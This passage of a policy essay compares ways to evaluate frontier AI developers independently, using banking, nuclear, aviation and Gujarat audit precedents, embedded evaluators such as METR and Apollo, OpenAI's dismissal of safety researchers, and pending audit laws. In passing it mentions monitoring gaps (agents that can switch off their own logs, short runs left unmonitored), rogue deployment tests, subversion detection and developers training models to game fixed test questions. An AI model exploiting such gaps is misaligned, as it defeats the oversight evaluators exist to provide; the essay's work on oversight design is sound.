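In the full model, banks also respond to how they are supervised. According to the published version of *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union*, centralisation makes local supervisors inspect harder and banks take less risk when the central and local supervisors' aims differ only a little, but it has the opposite effects when their aims differ a lot. In the 2016 version, Carletti and colleagues note that when aims differ a lot, information may be worse than if the local supervisors were fully independent or the centre collected it itself.

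This makes it risky for a central body to issue verdicts based on other people's evaluations. The EU's AI Office, for example, can appoint outside experts to evaluate an AI model on its behalf. Experts who thought its fines too harsh might investigate less thoroughly than they would for a report of their own. The theoretical model doesn't show how common this would be, but it suggests that a central body should either choose evaluators who share its standards or have its own staff take part in the investigation.

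However, staff who stay at headquarters may miss a lot. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, studied what happened after a US bank regulator closed some of its field offices. The banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks in the same area at the same time, partly because they were now farther from their supervisor. These changes made them more likely to fail.

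The European Central Bank (ECB) tries to combine local knowledge with central decisions through joint supervisory teams. Each of the euro area's largest banks has its own team of staff from the ECB and national supervisors. An ECB coordinator, usually from a different country than the bank, leads the team. The national staff know the bank, its language and the local law, while the coordinator is less likely to have a stake in the success of a national champion. The team prepares decisions, but the ECB makes them, so that banks in different countries get similar treatment.

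A similar team at a frontier developer might include resident evaluators, who stay there for a year or more, and a leader who has worked at other developers. The leader could recognise that the developer's monitoring was unusually weak, and the resident evaluators would know where to find the evidence. Because the leader would take part in the investigation, the central body would also depend less on what the resident evaluators chose to pass on. The problem in the Carletti model would remain, because the resident evaluators could still avoid looking for a flaw if they disliked what the central body would do about it.

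### The case for several evaluators

A central body that uses the same methods at every developer will also repeat its mistakes at every developer. Suppose five developers use the same training method, which has given all their models the same hidden flaw, and any evaluator's methods have a 20 per cent chance of being unable to detect it. A single central body then has a 20 per cent chance of missing the flaw everywhere. Five evaluators, one at each developer, would miss it at one developer on average, as would the central body. But if their methods fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2^5, or about 0.03 per cent, and any evaluator that finds the flaw can tell the others what to look for.

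Real evaluators are less independent than this. In the network's hacking tests, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia all used the same two public sets of tasks, and for one set they also used software written by the American institute. Sharing made their results easier to compare, but any mistake in the software would have affected all of them. Five organisations that share tests, tools and former colleagues may have little more variety than one. A central body could get some variety by having two teams examine the same model without seeing each other's results.

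Developers can also prepare for a test that never changes. If a central body gave every model the same 200 questions about hacking, a developer that learned the questions could train its model to refuse those 200 and change nothing else. Banks seem to have done something similar before visits from the tougher federal examiners. Agarwal and colleagues found that reported profits, expenses and bad loans began to change as these examinations approached, which they call "window-dressing". The short time between examinations limited how much banks could do this.

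An evaluator can keep its questions secret and replace them regularly, but replacing them makes it harder to compare a model tested in March with one tested in September. To correct for this, the evaluator can give the old and new questions to the same open model. If that model answers 60 per cent of the old questions and 50 per cent of the new ones, the new set is probably harder, and the evaluator can take this into account. The adjustment is imperfect because questions that are harder for one model may be easier for another.

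Having several evaluators share responsibility for the same company brings its own problems. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, mentions a "good cop/bad cop" argument for dual bank supervision, in which banks tell the gentler supervisor more because they fear the stricter one. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that the American system worked this way, since state supervisors reversed federal downgrades. They also found that supervision was stricter when federal and state examiners both examined a bank every period than when they took turns.

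The failure of Washington Mutual in 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, shows how much harm disagreement between supervisors can do. A congressional investigation largely blamed inconsistent oversight by two federal agencies for the delay in correcting the bank's problems. Several evaluators of a frontier developer can usefully publish conflicting findings, but somebody still has to decide whether the developer must act on them.

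### Should evaluators work at more than one developer?

One private organisation can apply the same method at several developers. METR did this at four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report*, though it tried not to invite comparisons between them. The proposed ban on being embedded at one developer while working at another would make this harder, but Reuters based its report of the proposal on a single unnamed source.

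The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable. An evaluator who reads one developer's training code and then advises another could reveal a secret without meaning to, perhaps just by asking "have you tried doing this in the opposite order?"

But people who have seen only one company find it hard to tell what is unusual. Suppose a developer's monitoring system ignores any agent that runs for less than a minute. Its staff may think this is normal, and an evaluator with no other experience may believe them. Someone who also works at a competitor that monitors every agent would ask why the short runs are ignored. If the rule covered whole organisations and each of five developers had its own evaluator, no evaluator could compare any two of them.

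A rule that covers only individuals would do less damage, because colleagues embedded at different developers could compare what they find, as far as their confidentiality agreements allow. They could make this easier by agreeing on a list of factual questions beforehand, much as the Singaporean and Korean institutes did. Each team would record, for instance, whether monitoring covers every internal agent and whether an agent can switch off its own logs. A colleague not embedded at any developer could then compare the answers without seeing any training code. The answers would still need protection, because they would reveal weaknesses that an attacker could use.

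A waiting period before an evaluator moves to another developer would also protect secrets, since a training method is usually less valuable after a year. But the evaluator's knowledge of the first developer would be out of date by then, so they would be comparing one developer's past practices with another's current ones.

Developers would raise the same objection to a central body, because its inspectors would also carry secrets from one company to the next. The difference is that a legislature could give these inspectors the right to work at every developer and make it a crime for them to disclose what they learn.

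## How can an evaluator with inside access stay independent?

A law that gives inspectors a right of access to every developer can't make them willing to criticise what they find. Evaluators can lose that willingness, or the freedom to act on it, in several ways, most of which depend more on the terms of the arrangement than on whether the evaluator is public or private.

| Threat to independence | Private evaluator | Central body |
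|---|---|---|
| The developer selects the evaluator | Usual at present | Only if developers can choose between supervisors |
| The developer pays the evaluator | Sometimes, as with Accenture at Anthropic | Mainly if a developer can take its fees elsewhere |
| The developer controls access | Yes | Yes, unless the law compels access |
| The developer edits the report | Yes, through approval or redaction | Seldom, though secrecy laws may limit what the body publishes |
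| The developer hires the evaluator's staff | Yes | Yes |
| The evaluator works at the developer every day | If embedded | If the body stations inspectors there |
| A government wants a particular finding | Indirectly, through grants and contracts | Yes |

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can distort the results even if every evaluator is honest. If five evaluators would catch 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent of serious flaws, a developer that wants a report with few findings can study their past work and choose the one that would catch 30 per cent. An evaluator drawn at random would catch 50 per cent on average.

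Taking money from the company it evaluates threatens an evaluator's independence mainly when the company can stop paying. The federal agency that supervised Washington Mutual relied on fees from the savings banks it oversaw, and Washington Mutual supplied as much as 15 per cent of its revenue. A bank that disliked the agency could switch to another supervisor, and the agency would lose its fees. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also gets most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but a reactor's owner cannot switch to another regulator.

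### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on this subject tested pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many polluting plants there had to choose and pay private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to change these terms for about half of 473 plants, selected at random. The other plants continued under the old terms.

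The two-year experiment began in 2009 and changed several things at once for the treatment plants:

- a random draw decided which auditor went to which plant;
- a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements;
- an independent team went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

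Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that some were made up. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

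Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully at the treatment plants, so the improvement can't be due only to the new system attracting more honest people. But the experiment can't show how much each measure contributed, because every treatment plant got the random draw, the central payment and the re-checks together. The bonus for accuracy came a year later, so comparing the two years gives a hint of its effect, but by then auditors had also had a year to learn that the re-checks were real. To separate the effects of just the three original measures, Duflo and colleagues would have needed eight groups, one for each combination, with about 59 plants in each.

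A developer could not reproduce the Gujarat scheme just by paying its evaluators through an intermediary. The re-checks may have accounted for much of the scheme's effect, and they are harder to do for AI. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare both readings with a legal limit. If METR judges that a company's agents probably could not sustain a rogue deployment, a second team can rerun some of the tests, but it may interpret the same results differently even if both teams are honest. The plants also had a reason to respond to truthful reports because the state regulator could punish them, whereas an honest report on an AI developer may change little if nobody can act on it.

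### Working inside the company

Gujarat's auditors made short visits to plants. An evaluator who spends a year at a developer has more time to find faults, but may also befriend the staff and start to see problems as they do. Banking, nuclear power and aviation have long experience of this problem.

The largest American banks have resident examiners, who work for the government but spend much of their time at the bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 of them at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in London lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. A Senate investigation found that the bank withheld information from the examiners, and that the examiners failed to pursue repeated breaches of risk limits that the bank did report. Even a large resident team can miss a large problem, though this case doesn't show how many other problems the team prevented.

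After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine its own supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to banks and hesitated to speak up inside their own organisation. One supervisor told him they had seen capture, in which examiners come to share the interests of the firm they oversee, happen within three weeks. That is one person's impression, but if it is roughly right, moving examiners every few years won't prevent capture.

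The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant and limits their time at one site to seven years. The limit gives inspectors time to learn a complicated plant but keeps them from spending a whole career alongside the same managers. It is a sensible compromise, but no experiment seems to have compared it with shorter or longer limits.

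Resident inspectors were working at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while leaking acid ate a hole in the lid of its reactor vessel. When workers found the hole in 2002, only a thin steel lining remained at the bottom. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had done so largely to spare the owner money, but the agency's leaders disputed this. Limits on how long resident inspectors can stay at one plant would not have changed how officials elsewhere weighed the owner's costs.

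The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went further and let Boeing select and pay its own employees to do much of the work of certifying its aircraft. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people after software pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to faulty sensor readings. The FAA had delegated much of the assessment of that software to Boeing.

A 2020 congressional investigation cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of responding employees who did this work said they felt undue pressure. The investigators also found that some of these employees had not told the FAA about problems they knew of, and that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers. Congress then required the FAA to approve the people Boeing selects and banned the company from interfering with them.

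The Boeing case is a much better argument against letting a developer's own safety staff, even excellent engineers, certify its models for the government than it is against embedded evaluators. METR's staff at Anthropic have access like an employee's, but Anthropic doesn't decide their salaries or promotions.

### Who pays AI evaluators?

METR gets most of its funding from donations by foundations, wealthy individuals, the UK AI Security Institute and others. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Barnes had earlier written in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding. The newer, stricter rule is better because an employee who holds shares in a developer has a financial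 interest in what METR says about it.

METR still accepts large amounts of free computing from developers. Thieves spent $600,000 of credits with its stolen API key, which gives some idea of what this access is worth. If a developer withdrew it, METR's research would become considerably more expensive. METR also has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. The contract provides only a small part of METR's income, but METR could lose it by criticising the Office.

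Other ties are not financial. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. METR's confidentiality rules also limit what its employees can say. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff not to use non-public information when commenting on developers, and to avoid sweeping judgements about them outside official communications. These rules protect secrets and discourage careless claims, but they mean that any warning based on what staff learned inside a company has to come through METR's official reports.

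For-profit evaluators have a different problem because the developers they evaluate are also their customers. Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it evaluates to pay a fair market price. According to Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses work whose payment depends on the outcome, takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and recuses staff with a financial interest in them. These rules stop a developer from paying for a particular verdict, but they don't remove the evaluator's hope of another contract.

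Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, in January 2026. Apollo Research (2026) expected that, as a nonprofit, it would struggle to meet growing demand for its work. This is reasonable, because a field that depends on donations can shrink when donors lose interest. But the company also has a team that builds tools for monitoring AI agents. Its research and product groups work closely together, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026).

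At OpenAI, Apollo is checking whether the company could detect the reasoning behind subversion. Apollo sells monitoring, so it would benefit from finding that developers' monitoring is poor. But OpenAI could also be a valuable customer, which gives Apollo a reason to report favorably. Outsiders cannot tell which incentive is stronger. Apollo's recusal rule does not address this conflict, because the whole company has a stake in the result.

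A developer might also buy the evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is a good sign, but most small firms would find such an offer hard to ignore, and even the possibility of one gives their owners a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that the question is both whether an auditor takes money and whether it would lose business after an unfavourable report. The donations METR receives protect it from losing income in this way, but not from losing access.

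### Can six people cover a developer?

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag after METR's arrangement with Anthropic became public. In his experience, auditors of large computer systems find real problems in the areas they have time to examine, and everyone then treats the rest as sound. He wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

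Six people can't examine everything. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so placing six at each of five developers would require more than 60 per cent of them. But the 65 examiners at JPMorgan show that having many examiners isn't enough, and a small team can do good work on a narrow question.

Having too few evaluators also threatens independence. A team with far more documents than it can read will be tempted to ask the company's staff which ones matter, which lets the developer partly select the evidence it is judged on. The team can reduce this influence by drawing some records at random. If a random sample contains no violations, the team can estimate an upper limit on how common they are, which it couldn't do using records picked by a manager, even a helpful one.

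### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigators.

The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. While OpenAI was looking for the source of the leak, its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt. He was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had contracted him to help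 analyse the logs of the attack. METR has since hired him. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to *The Information*.

OpenAI says that the three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR they had violated its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. In a public statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company mentioned a breach of trust beyond what the three had described, but gave no details. OpenAI also said that it had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

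The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, but says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and had first removed company secrets from the proposal.

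Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, which she had once needed to access for her work. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

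Outsiders can't settle this dispute. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the same secrets or risking a lawsuit, and the three have an obvious interest in having their own version believed. But a company that dismisses its main contact with outside investigators without giving him a written reason should expect other employees to guess at the reason.

Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. Balesni said they feared their personal phones would be searched, according to CNBC. Korbak and Balesni are on the same side of the dispute over the dismissals, but the fear they describe would be reasonable whichever side is right.

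### Protected contact

Employees can tell evaluators things that no record contains. Suppose a developer's monitoring system sends its alerts to an inbox that nobody has opened since March. An evaluator who sees in the logs that the alerts were sent may conclude that monitoring works. An engineer could correct this mistake in a minute, but might stay silent if speaking up carried even a 5 per cent risk of losing a very well-paid job. The evaluator would then publish a favourable report in good faith. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang said she worried employees would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on".

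In their letter to OpenAI's leadership, the three asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz thinks the quality of those rules will be an early test of whether the company means what it says about openness. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, but the terms it gave Apollo Research six weeks later still restrict conversations with employees not on its approved list.

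Useful rules would name the subjects staff can discuss and provide a secure channel the company does not read. They would also require the developer to give written reasons before punishing anyone for contact with an evaluator, and let someone outside the employee's chain of command review the case. Employees would then not have to guess which conversations were safe, and the developer could still punish an employee who gave a training method to a competitor.

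A central body can offer whistleblowers stronger protection if the law provides it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a superior with the power to act. It does not list private evaluators among the recipients, so a safety employee has clearer protection when writing to the attorney general than when talking to a METR evaluator working inside the company.

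### Political pressure

Politicians can still put pressure on a public body that is legally protected from developers. In 1987 five US senators met federal supervisors who were examining Lincoln Savings, a California savings bank. Its owner, Charles Keating, had raised large sums for the senators. The supervisors' San Francisco office recommended that the government take control of the bank, but their agency moved the case to Washington instead. Lincoln stayed open until 1989, and its failure cost taxpayers roughly $3 billion.

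The senators had no authority over the examination. The White House has much more direct influence over an AI institute that has no statute of its own, as Collin Burns's brief time as CAISI's director suggests. Without falsifying a test, an administration that wanted good news about American models could cut the testing budget, leave the report unpublished, or appoint a director who didn't ask awkward questions.

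An elected government should be able to decide how much risk the public should accept, but not to change the measurement of that risk. A legislature could protect the measurement by giving the evaluator's director a fixed term, guaranteeing the budget for several years, and requiring that results be published by a set date with redactions only for security. The drawback is that a stubborn director with a fixed term can keep using a bad test for years.

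### Testing the remedies

Under pooled funding, the company being evaluated does not pay its evaluators directly. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that developers contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay the evaluators. It estimates that a top company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, so five such companies would provide between $50 million and $250 million. By comparison, METR's $71 million in new commitments was exceptional for an evaluator.

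Anthropic also says that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. The weakness of a pooled fund is that developers could stop contributing. If one company supplies 40 per cent of the money, the fund's managers will hesitate to choose that company's harshest critic to evaluate it. A compulsory levy would solve this, but it would require a law. Koivula and Tlaie also propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, start the fund. This is practical but gives the industry influence over the rules from the beginning.

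Assigning evaluators at random prevents a developer from choosing its own evaluator or rewarding a lenient one with more work. This requires several evaluators who can do the same job. Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke, but there are only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations, according to Andrew Freedman of the policy nonprofit Fathom. Perhaps three of them could competently examine a particular biological risk, and one of those might have a conflict of interest. Picking randomly between the other two would still prevent the developer from choosing. The developer could object to an evaluator with poor security, but someone else should rule on the objection so that the developer can't use objections to choose its evaluator.

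Rotating evaluators is the usual way to keep them from becoming too familiar with a developer, but it wastes knowledge. If a team needs three months to learn how a developer works, a six-month stay leaves half the time for investigation, while a two-year stay leaves seven-eighths. Replacing two of six people every eight months would give each person two years and keep some experienced staff there at all times. Current stays are too short to need rotation, since Apollo's stay at OpenAI lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks. Evaluators on such short visits have more reason to worry about whether the developer will invite them back.

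Rotating staff also doesn't change their organisation's relationship with the developer. Koivula and Tlaie would therefore rotate evaluation organisations that work with only one AI company. This makes sense for a small firm with a single large client, but it would remove whichever organisation knew the developer best. A central body can't be replaced this way, so it can only rotate its staff, as American bank and nuclear regulators do.

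A cooling-off period prevents an evaluator from going straight to work for the developer. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, found that credit-rating analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers. In American bank supervision, by contrast, the comparison of alternating supervisors found no support for the idea that hopes of industry jobs cause leniency. Senior US bank examiners nevertheless have to wait a year before working for a bank they recently examined.

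A similar rule barring AI evaluators from moving to AI companies would make them harder and more expensive to recruit. Barnes says that METR's recruitment already depends partly on its fundraising because AI companies' pay is rising so fast. The rule could cover only the developer that the person evaluated, and the evaluator's organisation could pay part of their salary while they wait. People who move from a developer to an evaluator need a rule too, because they may hold shares in the developer that they can't sell for some time. They could evaluate other developers until they have sold the shares, though a bad report on a competitor might also raise the shares' value.

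Publication rights protect a finding once the evaluator has it, but they don't help if the developer chose an evaluator who was unlikely to look for the problem or withheld the records that would have revealed it. They also don't remove the evaluator's fear of losing the next visit, which METR and Redwood acknowledged after the Hugging Face investigation. A developer could reduce that fear by committing to a second visit before it sees the first report, and agreeing to cancel it only for a proven security breach. The evaluator could then publish an unwelcome finding and return to check whether the developer had fixed the problem.

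## Which institutional designs have been proposed, and how do they compare?

Researchers and legislators have proposed several systems for supervising frontier AI developers. These differ mainly in who chooses the evaluators, where the evaluators work and whom they must tell when they find a fault. The evaluators could be private firms that the developer picks, private auditors whom the state licenses, government testers, government inspectors stationed at the developer, or private evaluators who work at the developer and report to a central body.

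These designs can also divide the work between public bodies and private auditors. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) splits an audit into developing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it, and distinguishes between audits of a company's governance, security and models. Based on a study of auditing in nine other settings, it recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical audits of models, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access, because the information is sensitive and developers' claims are expensive to verify. It would leave governance audits, security audits and black-box tests mostly to private auditors under public oversight.

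### Evaluators chosen by the developer

The embedded programmes of 2026 all let the developer pick its evaluators, and Illinois has made a version of this design compulsory. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) is the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditor must have suitable experience and get all the materials it needs (DLA Piper, 2026).

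This design can start quickly because nobody has to build an agency or agree on a licensing exam. Inspection schemes that companies set up for themselves can also grow into serious institutions. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 German entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers after a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865. The association became the first TÜV, part of a system that now inspects cars and medical devices.

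An auditor that the developer chooses can still investigate thoroughly. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by AVERI, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from an audit of particular systems over a limited period (AAL-1) to continuous checks that should remain reliable even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor (AAL-4). These levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies, unlike the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator can access. If every report stated its assurance level, readers could tell a two-week review from a year of continuous work even when both found nothing.

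Auditors have a reason to be lenient, because they want to keep the developer as a client. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Supporters of AI auditing know about this problem, and *Frontier AI Auditing* has an appendix on the risks of "auditee pays" arrangements and the alternatives. Making audits compulsory, as Illinois has, stops a developer from avoiding them but not from choosing a lenient auditor.

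### Private auditors licensed or registered by the state

A state can limit that choice by deciding who may call themselves an auditor. California enacted two laws of this kind on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), auditors with demonstrated expertise in the risks of AI. The agency must consider their technical staff, methods and independence. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result.

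The other law, AB 1405, covers a broader group. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date an unregistered person may not sell or conduct a "covered" audit. Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or retaliate against their own employees for certain kinds of whistleblowing. SB 813 defines a covered audit as an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, it would probably exclude voluntary investigations such as METR's work on the Hugging Face attack.

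Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) expressly rules out such a duty, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework. Companies have a modest incentive to get audited, because a court can consider an audit when someone sues over harm from an AI system, though the audit doesn't settle the case. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the laws are a first step towards audit requirements. Other governments are considering similar systems. DLA Piper reports that Virginia has ordered a study of IVOs, and that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license them.

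The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that licensing would attract former AI company engineers, insurance experts and staff from government institutes. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The government would set the objectives, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way to meet them. Each would build a track record that customers and officials could judge.

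Auditors might compete to be lenient instead, because the developer is the customer. Suppose again that five evaluators would catch 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent of serious flaws. A licence that excluded everyone below 50 would raise the lowest rate a developer could choose from 30 to 50 per cent, but a developer that wanted few findings could still avoid the evaluator that catches 70 per cent. The agency would also need to know these rates, and nobody does. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405, arguing that AI auditing lacks objective standards, so a registry would promote audits of inconsistent quality. The Chamber represents companies that might have to pay for audits, but the wide variation between institutes running the same test supports its argument.

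### A public body that tests models itself

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the government test AI systems in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a programme of standardised, classified tests for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over source code, training data, weights and training details. A developer that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

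The bill would give the Department of Energy the right to obtain evidence that the British and American institutes can only request. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025) presents this as a remedy for risks that grow "unchecked and underreported". The department is a plausible choice because its laboratories design America's nuclear weapons, so it has long experience of guarding secrets and doing classified research.

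However, a bad result would have no direct consequence, because the bill bars the release of a system only if its developer has not taken part. The Department of Energy would give the developer a report, recommend safeguards, and use the results to advise Congress on permanent oversight, including licensing and possibly nationalisation. This makes sense as a way to gather evidence for a later law, but in the meantime the developer could release a system that had failed every test.

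The bill also provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out. The Department of Energy could therefore lawfully demand a model's weights and still be unable to afford the computing to test them. The blog considers the bill effectively a form of regulation, because it attaches a penalty to the duty to supply information.

### Public inspectors inside developers

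Government inspectors based at each developer would see much more than finished models. Neither the Hawley bill nor its main rival in the House provides for them, but the idea has partial support elsewhere. Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies need extensive access to facilities as well as models. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter from Secure AI Now, cites the precedent of nuclear power, for which the United States created a regulator that could inspect working plants and see proprietary information.

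Secure AI Now wants Congress to make assessments like METR's *Frontier Risk Report* compulsory. But it asks for third-party assessors, who need not be government employees, so it supports compulsory inside access more clearly than it supports resident public inspectors.

Such a body would need a lot of staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that public auditing could require hundreds of employees in a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU, as nuclear safety does. If we assume, for illustration, an average cost of $300,000 per person, 200 staff would cost $60 million a year. That is six times CAISI's budget but less than the British institute's, so governments could afford it. Finding 200 qualified people would be much harder, and even a fully staffed body might fail to act, as the Davis-Besse reactor case shows.

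### Embedded private evaluators who report to a central body

A government that can't hire enough experts could require private evaluators to report to it. The closest bill to this is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte (R-CA) introduced with Lori Trahan (D-MA) and four others. It would require "very large" developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. A very large developer is one that, over the previous three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

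The IVO would assess the developer continuously, including its internal use of models. It would have a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems, as far as its work reasonably required. This would be hard to do without spending time at the company, though the bill doesn't provide for evaluators to be based there.

Several of the bill's terms address weaknesses in the voluntary agreements:

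- The IVO must report at least every six months, and sends each report to Commerce and the developer simultaneously, so the developer can't negotiate over the wording first.
- Commerce can order another assessment to reproduce a finding, much as the independent team in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements.
- If an official thinks a public report hides too much, Commerce must review the redaction within 30 days. METR's arrangement with Anthropic has no such referee, as far as the public knows.
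- An IVO loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy.

The licensing rule gives an IVO a strong, perhaps too strong, reason to report faults. An IVO could protect itself by recommending 200 corrections in every report, which would make the three important ones hard to find. The bill also shields IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. This would help small organisations enter the market but leave Commerce as almost the only check on a careless IVO.

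The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the bill would replace a patchwork of state rules with one national standard. The bill lets the developer choose and pay its IVO, which is a serious flaw because the design depends on the IVO's willingness to report its client. Commerce could remove the flaw by assigning IVOs itself.

Assigning the evaluators would not stop a duty to report from discouraging frank conversation. An engineer might tell a METR researcher over lunch that a monitor was broken, but say nothing if the researcher had to tell the government, especially if the company's lawyers had warned staff about fines. Evaluators who thought Commerce was too harsh might also search less thoroughly for problems, as the banking models predict.

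### Where the laws and bills stand

| Measure | Status | Effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 | Annual audits from 1 January 2028 for those with revenue above $500 million |
| California SB 813 | Enacted 9 September 2026 | No duty to hire an IVO |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted 9 September 2026 | No duty to hire an auditor; auditors who do covered work must register |
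| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in the Senate 29 September 2025 | Would have to take part in Energy's tests before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House 23 July 2026 | The largest would have to hire a licensed IVO |

Neither federal bill seems close to passing. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) showed no action on the Senate bill after its referral to committee, and as of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed none on the House bill. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though their sponsors could reintroduce them.

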